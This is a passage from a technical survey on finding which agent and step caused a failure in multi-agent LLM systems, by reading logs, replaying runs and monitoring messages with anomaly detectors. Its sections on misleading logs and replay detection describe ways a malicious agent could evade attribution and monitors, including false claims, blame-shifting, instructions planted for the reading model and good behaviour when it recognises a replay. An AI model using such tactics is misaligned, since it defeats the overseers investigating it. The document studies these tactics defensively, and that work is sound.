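5. **Test each suspect.** The model judges whether a minimal repair at that step would have prevented the failure. It does this by reasoning alone, without running the system again.

The permits log contains only the address of the city's page. EMFA could trace the total back to step 2, but it would find twelve plausible numbers there and nothing to show that they were wrong. If the log included the page itself, the model could detect at stage 3 that the Searcher's figures came from the 2023 column.

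Three earlier methods work along similar lines. CHIEF, from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), turns the log into a layered graph of causes, works down through it from the large subtasks to single steps, and then reasons about what would have happened otherwise. The method in *FALAT* (2026) starts from an estimate, based on the task, of where the error is likely to be. It discards candidates by the kind of link between steps, checks the ones that are left, and searches again around the best. ECHO, from *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025), summarises the log at several levels of detail and takes a vote among several analyses. EMFA's developers compared all four with plain reading, without giving any method the correct answer:

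| Method | Hand-crafted logs: agent | Hand-crafted logs: step | Generated logs: agent | Generated logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once (GPT-4o) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| ECHO | 67.9% | 26.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| FALAT | 73.0% | 29.1% | 59.7% | 38.0% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

All four are far better than plain reading with GPT-4o at finding the step, but the order among them is much less certain. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the hand-crafted logs is two logs out of 58. Some of the other methods' figures come from their own papers, and Chen and colleagues could not match ECHO's published results when they tried to rebuild it without its developers' code.

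The comparison also leaves out a stronger result on the generated logs. The method in *Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) also traces backwards, but then gives the suspects to a small team of agents. One proposes explanations, another tests them with tools (by rerunning code, for example), and a third decides. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a memory of confirmed error patterns, the method found the right step in 59.5% of the generated logs and 29.3% of the hand-crafted ones. Without the memory, it found the right step in 58.7% of the generated logs but the right agent in only 49.2%, so in at least 9.5% of them it chose the labelled step but not the labelled agent. An investigator can avoid most such contradictions by taking the agent's name from the chosen step.

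The ablation of EMFA, which removed one part at a time, gives better evidence that tracing helps. When the model chose suspects directly, without the traced chain or the loops, step-level accuracy fell from 32.8% to 19.0% on the hand-crafted logs and from 50.0% to 29.4% on the generated ones. With suspects from loops only, it fell to 1.7% and 13.5%. With suspects from the chain only, the model identified the correct step in one fewer hand-crafted log and 21 fewer generated logs. The larger drop on the generated logs is odd, since they have ten steps or fewer and so little room for a loop. Removing either source of suspects also cuts the maximum length of the shortlist from four to two, which may account for part of the loss.

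EMFA also worked better with GPT-4o than with three more recent open models, which found the right step in 25% to 29% of the hand-crafted logs and about 40% of the generated ones. EMFA contains rules about whom to blame in recurring situations, such as when one agent writes a faulty plan and another carries it out. Its developers may have fitted these rules and the instructions to GPT-4o and to the Who&When labels, since a general method would probably improve with newer models.

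### Does the tracing help every model?

Two groups rebuilt the competing methods, each using a single model for all of them, and got opposite results on whether Li and colleagues' method beats all-at-once reading. With GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues' version of the method found the right step in 43.5% of all 184 logs, compared with 17.9% for all-at-once reading. With Jev, Guo and colleagues' version found the right step in 20.7% of the hand-crafted logs and 39.7% of the generated ones, both lower than all-at-once reading. Their version of FALAT did no better.

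Each group was promoting its own method, and Guo and colleagues tested a version of Li and colleagues' method without its tools or memory. Still, all-at-once reading scored 18% in one study and 42% in the other on the same logs, a larger gap than most of those between the elaborate methods. Some of tracing's apparent benefit may come from compensating for a model that does badly when asked directly.

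A map of the information may not be enough, because a link between two steps shows that the second used the first, but not which of them was wrong. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the output as Honolulu and Quincy, which became the final answer. Guo and colleagues therefore have the model inspect selected hand-offs and judge whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, repeated an existing error, or introduced a new one. The links alone helped on some sets of logs and not others. Adding the inspections raised step-level accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets where they tested this. The full method reached 31.0% on the hand-crafted logs and 54.0% on the generated ones.

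Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, builds a graph of how errors spread and then chooses a step from it. With GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 logs and the right step in 52.7%. The graph contained the labelled step in 83.2% of the logs, so in about three logs out of ten the model chose a different step even though the labelled one was in the graph. DeFA still did poorly on long logs, finding the right step in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

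### What the agents saw

Who&When, like the permits log, records what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the culprit from such a log.

TraceElephant was built to measure the effect. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 by CaptainAgent's teams, 91 by Magentic-One and 44 by SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts are treated as separate components. A program placed between the agents and the language model recorded every request and reply, so the logs contain each agent's instructions, the messages and documents it was working from, and its output. Each log also comes with the system's set-up, including its code and the list of agents and tools.

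For the main test, GPT-4o could move around in a log and open any step to see its input and output. It also knew the correct answer to the task. Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the record:

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system set-up | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Hiding the inputs reduced performance more than hiding the set-up did, and it made finding the step harder to a greater degree than finding the agent. This is to be expected, because if the Coder adds up twelve wrong numbers, for example, only its input shows whether it received them or made them up.

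With fuller logs, the ranking of the procedures also changed. All-at-once reading found the right step in 28.1% of TraceElephant's failures, against 16.7% for step-by-step reading, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues had found. Chen and colleagues suggest that late in a long, detailed log, the step-by-step reader has more text than it can use. The best way to divide up a log therefore depends on the log and the model.

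For Magentic-One, the model's accuracy depended heavily on where the error occurred. It found the right step in 52% of cases when the error was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 8% when it was in the first. This team's decisive errors are concentrated near the beginning, where the orchestrator makes its plan, and a bad plan can look reasonable until the agents try to follow it.

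Chen and colleagues also tested the model's guesses by rerunning the system. The model proposed up to three suspect steps. They reran the system up to each one and added an instruction to steer the agent away from the alleged mistake. The model then checked the next three steps for signs of improvement. Step-level accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more logs out of 220. When the model wasn't given the correct answer, the gain was about three logs. The reruns stopped before the end of the task, so they could not show whether a correction would have made the task succeed.

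### Signals inside the model

A model may compute something useful while reading a log and still give a bad answer. To look for this, Zheng and colleagues used linear probes on seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). A model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers. For every step in a log, they computed a score *w* · *x* + *b* from the list *x* for the step's last word. They used training logs to set the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that labelled failure steps scored high and other steps scored low. On a new log, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

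The probe beat the best of three prompting methods in all 14 combinations of model and log type. On the generated logs, probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the small models' own answers were right in at most 24%. On the hand-crafted logs, probes found the right step in 18% to 29% of cases, and each model's best prompt found it in 4% to 18%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode which step failed but don't output it. The comparison is uneven, however, because only the probe was trained on labelled logs. It could have learned patterns in those logs that have little to do with understanding a failure, such as the tendency of Magentic-One's decisive errors to come early. A probe that simply favoured early steps by the orchestrator would score well on new logs from the same team. The paper doesn't report a control that uses only the step's position and the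 agent's name, which would have tested this. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that position carries some information. It trains a small network on artificial failure logs to score steps. Adding an explicit preference for early steps raised the network's accuracy from 27.0% to 29.6% on the generated logs and from 20.1% to 23.0% on the hand-crafted ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to extract the information, using a technique called grafting. It first finds the parts of the model that tended to attend to the labelled step in the training logs. On a new log, it takes a vote among those parts and feeds the winning step into the parts that produce the answer. Grafting had higher step-level accuracy than the best prompt in all 14 combinations, but it too used labelled logs to choose the parts.

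*MASPrism* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this objection because it uses no training on labelled failures. It has a model with 0.6 billion parameters read the log without generating any text, and uses two quantities that the model computes anyway. The first is surprise, which is −log *p* for a word to which the model gave probability *p*, and *N* is the average surprise over a step. The second is attention, the weight the model gives to an earlier step when it reads a later one.

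Surprising steps are often where a failure becomes visible, not where it began. Ranking by surprise alone put the labelled step among the top five in only 27% of the hand-crafted logs that were short enough for this test. Ranking earlier steps by the attention they received from the surprising ones raised this to 65%. The full method scores each earlier step *k* against each surprising step *m* by

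(*A*(*m*, *k*) / *Ā*(*m*)) × (1 + max(0, *N*(*m*) − *N*(*k*))),

where *A*(*m*, *k*) is the attention from *m* to *k* and *Ā*(*m*) is the average attention from *m* to all earlier steps. A step scores high if a surprising later step draws on it heavily and it looked normal when it happened. Liu and colleagues add up the scores and give a bonus to steps that several surprising ones point to.

This method found the right step in 27.6% of the hand-crafted logs and 36.5% of the generated ones, far above GPT-4o's results with any of Zhang and colleagues' three procedures. This is good evidence that a model produces useful clues just by reading the log, although Liu and colleagues designed the formula after looking at the same benchmark. None of this work shows that the largest models contain information missing from their written answers. Opus 5's written answers, at 50.8% and 35.7%, were better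 than the best probe on a small model.

### Why the exact step is hard to find

Missing inputs are the best-supported explanation for low step-level accuracy, because Chen and colleagues changed only what the model could see and measured the difference. But missing inputs can't be the whole explanation. If 21% of the Who&When failures are beyond reliable attribution, a perfect model should still find the faulty step in nearly 80% of them, and the best results are below 60% on the generated logs and below 40% on the hand-crafted ones. Even with complete logs, GPT-4o missed the step 70% of the time. None of these studies gave complete logs to a model as strong as Opus 5, which would be the most informative test.

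Disputed labels must explain some of the remaining mismatches between models' answers and the labels. MP-Bench's experts often disagreed about which steps were wrong, and DeFA's shortlists usually included the labelled step even when the model chose another. Those choices were probably a mix of mistakes and reasonable alternatives.

Researchers can get labels that nobody can dispute by causing the failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. Accuracy is much higher on inserted errors than on natural failures. On 300 of the text-only runs, Deng and colleagues' three models found the faulty step about 70% of the time when they read the whole log at once. Guo and colleagues used Jev and got 78.7% on Magentic-One's runs with inserted errors, compared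 with 24.1% on its natural failures.

Better labels are not the only reason for this. The runs are also shorter, and Jev was again less accurate on longer runs, with an accuracy of 74.4% on Magentic-One runs with four to seven agent steps and 52.6% on those with more. An inserted error may also stand out from the text around it. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's record of its instructions. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing, but a method that used it could have found the step without analyzing the failure.

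Developers should record what each agent receives and treat the model's answer as a place to start looking.

### Logs written to mislead

Almost all the errors in these collections are honest mistakes, and no agent was trying to avoid blame. The Who&When and TraceElephant failures come from ordinary attempts at benchmark questions, and the inserted errors in Who&When Pro imitate ordinary mistakes in areas such as perception, reasoning and planning. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can identify malicious agents, which can choose their words with the investigation in mind.

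A malicious Searcher could add "I checked the column heading" to its message, and if the log didn't include the page, nothing in it would contradict the claim. It could write so predictably that its step causes no surprise, or cite another agent's message as the source of its figures so that a tracing method follows the link to an innocent agent. It could also include an instruction to whatever model reads the log later. Step-by-step reading might stop at another agent's earlier, harmless slip and never reach the Searcher. These studies did not test any of these tactics. Their methods also assume that the name attached to each step is correct, so missing or false names would undermine them.

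## Running the system again

Log-based methods can only predict whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed, and EMFA's "repairs" are hypothetical. If the system can still be run, an investigator can test a correction by replay, which means restoring the state just before the suspect step, changing the action and letting the run continue.

### Restoring the state

A log of messages is not enough to restore a system's state. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, could not restore it from the published Who&When logs, so they had to run the tasks again with software that saved a checkpoint at every step. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, instead record every reply from the model and the tools. To replay a run, they restart the system and feed it the recorded replies in order, checking that each request matches the recorded one. At the suspect step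 they apply the repair, and the live model and tools take over.

Two restored states can look identical and still behave differently. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to restore 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, by rerunning the recorded code. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the old ones in printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as a different expiry time on a login token.

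One run passed every check both ways, but the two copies differed. In one copy, the resets had made repeated logins produce the same token. When a test program logged out of the latest session there, the logout also cancelled the token from the first session, so the program could no longer add a playlist, though it still could in the other copy. A sound repair tested in the copy with repeated tokens might therefore have failed for an unrelated reason.

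### How many runs are enough

Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, even though the model's temperature was 0, the setting that makes its output most predictable. Failures can disappear by chance too. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had agents retry tasks they had failed. Only 78 of 124 failures were systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two of three attempts.As a control, Canale and Soulis use what they call a placebo: they restore the same state, put the agent's own original action back, and let the run continue. The effect of a repair is then

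(share of runs that succeed after the repair) − (share that succeed after the original action).

They ran each condition five times for each of 62 failures by single agents in a simulated back office. They had kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself (3.5% of the time on average). Repairs proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Five runs per condition are reasonable for an average over 62 failures, but too few to show much about any one of them. For example, a rise from one success in five to four in five has a *p*-value of about 0.21.

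Suppose the run succeeds with probability *p*₁ after the original action and *p*₂ after the repair, and let *p̄* be the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the investigator needs about

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

runs per condition. If the repair raises success from 30% to 60%, the numerator is about 3.78 and the denominator is 0.09, so *n* is 42. That makes 84 runs to test one suspect step. A rise from 30% to 40% would take about 356 runs per condition, while a rise from 5% to 60% would take only about 11.

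Testing more steps also makes a false positive more likely. If an investigator tests 20 harmless steps at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter.

Ma and colleagues run each repair three times and count the suspicion as validated if at least two runs succeed. A useless repair would pass this test 22% of the time if the unrepaired run would succeed 30% of the time, but less than 1% of the time if it would succeed only 5% of the time. They compared their method with two ways of having the system criticise its own answer, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed runs. They did not compare it with replaying the runs unrepaired, so it is hard to tell how many of the validated suspicions passed by luck.

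### What a repair can show

Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, uses a language model to divide the log into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and to pick out a suspect step in each. The model then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions, and the system continues from there. The share of repaired runs that succeeded was 17.6% on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on easier tasks of the same kind, and 49.0% on mathematics problems given to a different team of agents.

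Of the 171 suspicions tested on the Who&When tasks, 27 were validated, 8 partly validated and 31 refuted. The other 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the repair. In one case, the repair was an instruction for the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool to do that. A failed repair therefore doesn't rule out the suspected step as the cause.

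A successful repair doesn't prove that the step was wrong, either. Suppose the investigator leaves the Searcher alone and changes the Orchestrator's request at step 1 to "copy the twelve numbers in the right-hand column". The run would succeed even though the original request was clear. Canale and Soulis accept this limit, and their score rewards a repair that works whether or not it is made at the earliest cause. But they guard against a related problem by deleting explanatory text from the replacement action, so that the model proposing the repair can't pass its plan to the agent.

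A rerun may also succeed even though the fault that caused the original failure remains. For example, one of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over a ten-year period. The web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data. On a blind rerun, the system correctly answered 30%, but reported that it had relied on general historical patterns.

Still, Luan and colleagues' results suggest that it matters where one intervenes. Across 536 failures, up to three complete reruns without guidance fixed 6.9%. A single intervention fixed 3.7% when made at a random step and 20.1% when made at a step that showed symptoms of trouble. The interventions at steps with symptoms also came with advice about the symptom, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the step chosen from the effect of the advice.

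### Counting the actions that go with failure

An investigator can also learn from reruns without proposing a repair. Programmers have long used spectrum analysis to find faulty code. They run a program on many tests, record which lines each test executes, and suspect the lines that run mostly in failing tests. For a team of agents, the investigator records actions instead of lines and suspects those that occur mostly in failed runs.

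One common formula, called Ochiai, gives an action the score

*f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *s*)),

where *f* is the number of failed runs that contain the action, *s* is the number of successful runs that contain it, and *F* is the number of failed runs altogether.

Suppose the permits team does its task 20 times and fails 10 times. The Searcher copies the 2023 column in 8 of the failures, and also in 2 of the successes, where the Checker catches the mistake. This action scores 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.80. The Orchestrator's request for the figures occurs in all 20 runs and scores 10/√(10 × 20) = 0.71. The ranking is right, but the margin is small given that one action is a serious mistake and the other is routine. The score also isn't a probability of guilt. An action that occurs in 5 failures and no successes scores 0.71 too, though it is more suspicious than the request.

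Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted the idea to agents in a method called FAMAS:

1. Run the failed task another 20 times from the beginning.
2. Have a language model convert each log into a list of entries, each giving an agent, its action and the resulting state.
3. Merge entries that mean the same thing, so that two differently worded versions of one web search count as the same action.
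4. Score every action in the original failed run and name the one with the highest score.

The score is *α* × *K* × (1 + *β*) × (1 + *γ*). Its core is another standard formula,

*K* = ½ × [*f*/*F* + *f*/(*f* + *s*)],

with a discount for repetition: a run that contains the action *m* times adds 0.9^(*m* − 1) to the count instead of 1. The share of the agent's actions that are this action is *β*. Of the runs in which the agent took part, *γ* is the share that contain the action. Both keep a rarely used agent from being overlooked. Finally, *α* = 1 + log(*m*)/log(1/0.9), where *m* is how often the action occurs in the failed run under investigation.

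The last factor is 1 for an action that occurs once and 7.6 for an action that occurs twice, whereas (1 + *β*)(1 + *γ*) can never exceed 4. FAMAS therefore strongly favours actions that the agents repeated in the failed run. This seems to help on Who&When, where FAMAS found the right action in 54 of the 184 logs, compared with 43 for a version without the special treatment of repetition.

| | Right agent | Right action |
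|---|---|---|
| FAMAS, generated logs | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| FAMAS, hand-crafted logs | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| FAMAS, all logs | 57.6% | 29.3% |
| Ochiai formula, all logs | 54.3% | 21.7% |

The 41.4% is not directly comparable with the log-reading results on the hand-crafted logs, which are all lower, because FAMAS names an action, and one action may cover several steps. If an agent made the same bad search at steps 3 and 21, FAMAS gets credit without choosing between them.

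Rerunning the system is also slow. Ge and colleagues needed an average of 38 minutes for a generated log and 248 minutes for a hand-crafted one, mostly for the reruns and for processing their logs. With 5 reruns instead of 20, the number of correct actions fell from 54 to an average of 46.

Spectrum analysis needs successes to compare the failures with. If all 20 reruns fail, *K* only measures how common an action is. Tarantula, a classic formula that depends heavily on successful runs, found the right action in just 2% of the logs, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the lack of successes. Many of the tasks may therefore have failed every time, in which case FAMAS was picking out actions the agents often took on tasks they could not do.

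An action may also correlate with failure because the failure caused it. If the Writer adds an apology whenever the figures look odd, the apology will score highly. Replaying the run without the apology would show that the apology didn't affect the outcome.

### Training a model on replayed and planted errors

Labelling logs by hand is too slow to produce the thousands of examples a specialised model needs, but replay can produce labels automatically. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with runs from six agent frameworks on programming, mathematics and general tasks. For each failed run, a language model that knew the correct answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the system continued from there. If it still failed, the model corrected the second step instead, and so on. The first step whose correction led to success became the label.

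They also took successful runs and corrupted a step chosen at random. If the run then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the cause. Together the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

The replay labels are less certain than they look, because the procedure tries each correction only once. Suppose a replay from any step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. If the true error is at step 10, the search has a 61% chance of stopping at one of the nine earlier steps.

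Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the data to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In training it earned half its reward for naming the right agent and half for the step, with partial credit for a near miss. They tested it on Who&When without giving it the answers to the tasks:

| Model | Generated logs: agent | Generated logs: step | Hand-crafted logs: agent | Hand-crafted logs: step |
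|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60.3% | 5.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |

After training, a small model matched a much larger 2025 model at finding the step and beat it at finding the agent. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which promotes a competing method, reports lower figures from a new test of AgenTracer. In that test, AgenTracer named the right agent in 50.0% of all 184 logs and the right step in 26.6%, compared with about 64% and 32% in the original results.

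In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on planted errors. They collected successful runs from six frameworks and had a language model sabotage chosen agents, either by changing what an agent read or by replacing what it wrote. The errors imitated the 14 failure modes in MAST. The team kept the 9,533 runs that then failed. *VerifyMAS* (2026) counts 24,843 errors in these runs, or 2.6 per run. The labels include every planted error, but the check established only that the run as a whole had failed, so some of the agents labelled faulty may have done nothing that affected the result.

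### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that learning to identify agents with planted errors often doesn't help a model much with natural failures. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of accused agents that were faulty with the share of faulty agents that the model accused, with 100 as a perfect score. For a model with 14 billion parameters, training on Aegis raised the agent-level score on planted errors from 35.8 to 76.5. On Who&When, which contains natural failures, the score rose from 49.9 to 51.1.

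Some weaker models gained more. One with 8 billion parameters raised its score on Who&When from 37.9 to 53.1 after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. But before training, this model wrote answers so long that they were cut off, so part of the gain probably came from learning to finish them.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap with ASCon, which they trained on an enlarged version of AgenTracer's data. ASCon identified the right step in 63.3% of the test runs from that collection and in 20.1% of the Who&When logs. The two collections differ in their tasks and teams as well as in how the errors arose.

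One likely reason for the gap is that a planted error interrupts a run that was going well, on a task the team can do, while natural failures are more common on tasks that are too hard for the team, where several things go wrong at once. The saboteur that writes the planted text also has its own style, which a model can learn to recognise. Kong and colleagues saw signs of this when, after two passes through the training data, scores on planted errors kept rising while scores on Who&When fell.

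Planted errors could be better practice for finding compromised agents, whose input someone has changed. Kong and colleagues did not test this, because the failures in Who&When are unintentional mistakes.

### When a replay is impossible or misleading

Some real-world actions can't be undone. Canale and Soulis can reverse a refund or an email because their customers and orders are simulated. A real company can restore its database, but it can't unsend an email, and rerunning the system might send another. The investigator can isolate the system and supply recorded replies, but this works only while the agents make the same requests as before, and a repair that changes their behaviour will lead to requests with no recorded reply.

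If the replay uses live services instead, they may have changed since the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, the system had made too many requests to Wikipedia, which refused one that it had answered in the original run. In the permits case, the city might have removed the 2023 column. The Searcher would then send the right figures, and its original mistake would look like a fluke.

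Finding errors that interact takes many runs. When either of two errors is enough to spoil the result, correcting only one doesn't fix it, so the investigator has to test pairs. A run of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs, and testing each one 42 times takes more than 51,000 runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the credit among interacting steps. Its method has the agent take a step again and measures how much the distribution of results shifts, so the investigator doesn't have to invent a correction. The evidence that it works comes from artificial cases with known causes.

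A malicious agent might recognise a replay, perhaps from the date or an obviously fake mail server, and behave well. If the Searcher sends the right column every time, the investigator may conclude that the original failure was bad luck. None of these studies tested such an agent.

Canale and Soulis's placebo offers some protection against an agent that behaves differently when the system is run again, though they did not design it for this. The investigator replays the Searcher's recorded message instead of asking the Searcher to act again, then compares the result with that of a run using a corrected message. This shows the effect of the recorded message, however the Searcher would behave now. The protection ends if the Searcher acts again later in the run, because those steps are generated anew.

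Spectrum analysis has no such protection, since every step of every rerun is live. The agent can escape notice without detecting the replay. If it sabotages one run in 20 at random, there is a 36% chance that it will behave well in all 20 reruns. Replaying a signed log would expose the difference if the agent were an ordinary program that always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model can answer differently for innocent reasons.

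## Spotting a suspect from the pattern of messages

Reading the log and rerunning the system both start after a failure. An operator may want to catch a bad agent earlier, while the agents are still working and nobody yet knows the right answer. Several research groups have built detectors that monitor the agents' messages for a sender that doesn't fit the pattern.

### How a detector scores an agent

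Suppose the Orchestrator of the permits team sends five Searchers to the city's page, and they share their figures with one another. Most detectors then work in four steps:

1. **Turn the messages into vectors.** A small language model converts each message into a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. **Draw the team as a graph.** Each agent is a node, and the links show who sends messages to whom.
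3. **Score the agents.** A neural network combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours and calculates how far the agent departs from normal behaviour.
4. **Cut off the highest scorers.** The software deletes their links, so the other agents no longer receive their messages.

One simple score is the negative of an agent's average similarity to everyone in the team, including itself. Two identical vectors have a similarity of 1. Suppose four Searchers copy the 2024 column and one copies the 2023 column. The similarity is 0.9 between any two of the four and 0.6 between the odd one and each of the others. The odd Searcher scores −(1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = −0.68, and each of the others scores −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.6)/5 = −0.86. The odd Searcher has the highest score, so the software cuts it off.

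In practice the gap would probably be much smaller. Two messages that list twelve permit figures for the same city have nearly the same vectors, even if one set of figures is wrong. The method should work better on a message whose topic or purpose differs from the others, such as a request for somebody's personal data.

### Learning what is normal

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard, a neural network, on runs in which they knew which agents were the attackers. They planted attackers in teams of GPT-4o-mini agents by instructing an agent to spread false answers, getting it to misuse a tool, or putting false records in its memory. After every round of discussion, G-Safeguard uses everything each agent has written so far and the messages sent along each link to estimate the probability that each agent is under attack. It then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

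G-Safeguard identified attackers with an accuracy of over 80% in CAMEL, a public framework in which agents play different roles. Against false memories, its accuracy was mostly above 75%, including for teams that ran on models it had not seen in training. It also limited the damage in a star-shaped team of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions. Over three rounds, the share of agents giving malicious or incorrect answers rose from 25% to 74% without a defence, but only to 29% with G-Safeguard. But in tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes tested.

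Labelled attacks are hard to come by, and tomorrow's attack may not resemble them. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained only on normal runs. To give the network something to detect, they picked agents at random and corrupted their vectors:

*x̃* = *x* + *α*‖*x*‖ × (*ε*/‖*ε*‖)

Here *x* is the vector of the agent's message, ‖*x*‖ is its length, *ε* is a random vector and *α* sets the strength of the corruption. The formula shifts the message's vector in a random direction, so nobody has to write a malicious text. The network takes as input the agent's own vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average for the whole team. It learns to place normal agents close together and corrupted ones far from them. BlindGuard then applies the average-similarity score to these new positions.

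A single vector for a long message can bury the few words that matter. XG-Guard, the detector that Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also gives every word its own vector. At both levels it averages the team's vectors to get the theme of the conversation, then measures each agent's distance from that theme. Its training also uses only normal runs: the network learns to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and not with that of another. The final score is

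message-level score + (covariance of the two levels) × word-level score.

The covariance is positive when both levels tend to suspect the same agents and negative when they disagree, which reverses the word-level score. When Pan and colleagues replaced this step with a plain average, detection of tool attacks fell to chance in the two network shapes they reported.

XG-Guard scores every word, so it can highlight the words that raised the alarm. In the published examples, these include "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlights punctuation too, because a comma's vector picks up meaning from the words around it. Even so, an investigator can tell from the highlights in seconds whether an alarm is worth investigating further.

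Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same attacks in four network shapes. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent (50% for guessing).

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to spread false answers | 98–100% | 56–84% | 87–99% |
| Misuse of tools | 98–100% | 80–94% | 99–100% |
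| False memories | 95–100% | 71–87% | 91–100% |

G-Safeguard does best here because it was trained on labelled attacks like those in the test. But when Miao and colleagues trained it on planted instructions and tested it on false memories, its AUC was 60% to 64%, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard.

The tests also made detection easier than it would be in practice. BlindGuard and XG-Guard always flag the three highest-scoring agents, and every attacked team contained exactly three attackers. A real operator wouldn't know how many attackers there were, and in a team with none, the same rule would cut off three innocent agents.

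### Checking a message before delivery

Cutting an agent's links cannot recall a password it has already leaked. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check each message before it arrives. Their software adds the message to a simulated copy of the graph and estimates how it would change the recipient, the other agents and the team as a whole. A second network, which has trained only on normal runs, then tries to reconstruct those simulated states. It does this well for familiar states and badly for unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error raises the alarm. The threshold is

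*m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where *m* is the median error in normal runs and MAD is the median distance of those errors from *m*. (The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation.)

In a test with false memories, SAIGuard flagged 99.0% of the malicious messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were malicious. Across four kinds of attack, including messages altered in transit, it cut the average attack success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%, while XG-Guard cut it to 16.5%. The size of SAIGuard's lead is unclear because XG-Guard did far worse in these tests than in its developers' own. Against false memories, XG-Guard reduced attack success from 51% to 39% in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but from 22% to 4% on average in Pan and colleagues'.

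Shi and colleagues look at the whole team because of a pilot with six agents. After a tool attack on one of them, no agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the team's combined state changed by 52%. They conclude that an attack can look harmless at each agent and still add up to a large change across the team. The 52% figure is less alarming if the combined state is a sum or an average. It could then change that much only if the agents' vectors largely canceled one another out, which would make even small changes look large in percentage terms.

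SAIGuard flags messages instead of agents, and it discards a flagged message or has the sender rewrite it. This keeps useful agents in the team. But a flag doesn't prove that the sender is at fault, because an attacker may have changed a message that was harmless when the sender wrote it.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the monitor. The graph includes tools as well as agents. The monitor checks whether each agent or tool keeps to its role, whether each message carries something like a planted instruction, and whether a whole path through the graph leads to harm. The last check covers cases that the others miss. For example, one agent may be allowed to read customer files and another to send email, but a path from the files to an outside address is a leak. Case studies on an email assistant and Magentic-One show that the monitor can catch such problems,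 but they don't measure how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm.

### What the reading model attends to

The reading model's attention is another source of evidence, which MASPrism uses to find failed steps. A model has many attention heads, and each gives its own weights to the earlier words. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B spreads these weights differently over unreliable messages, and introduces A-Trust, a detector based on this difference.

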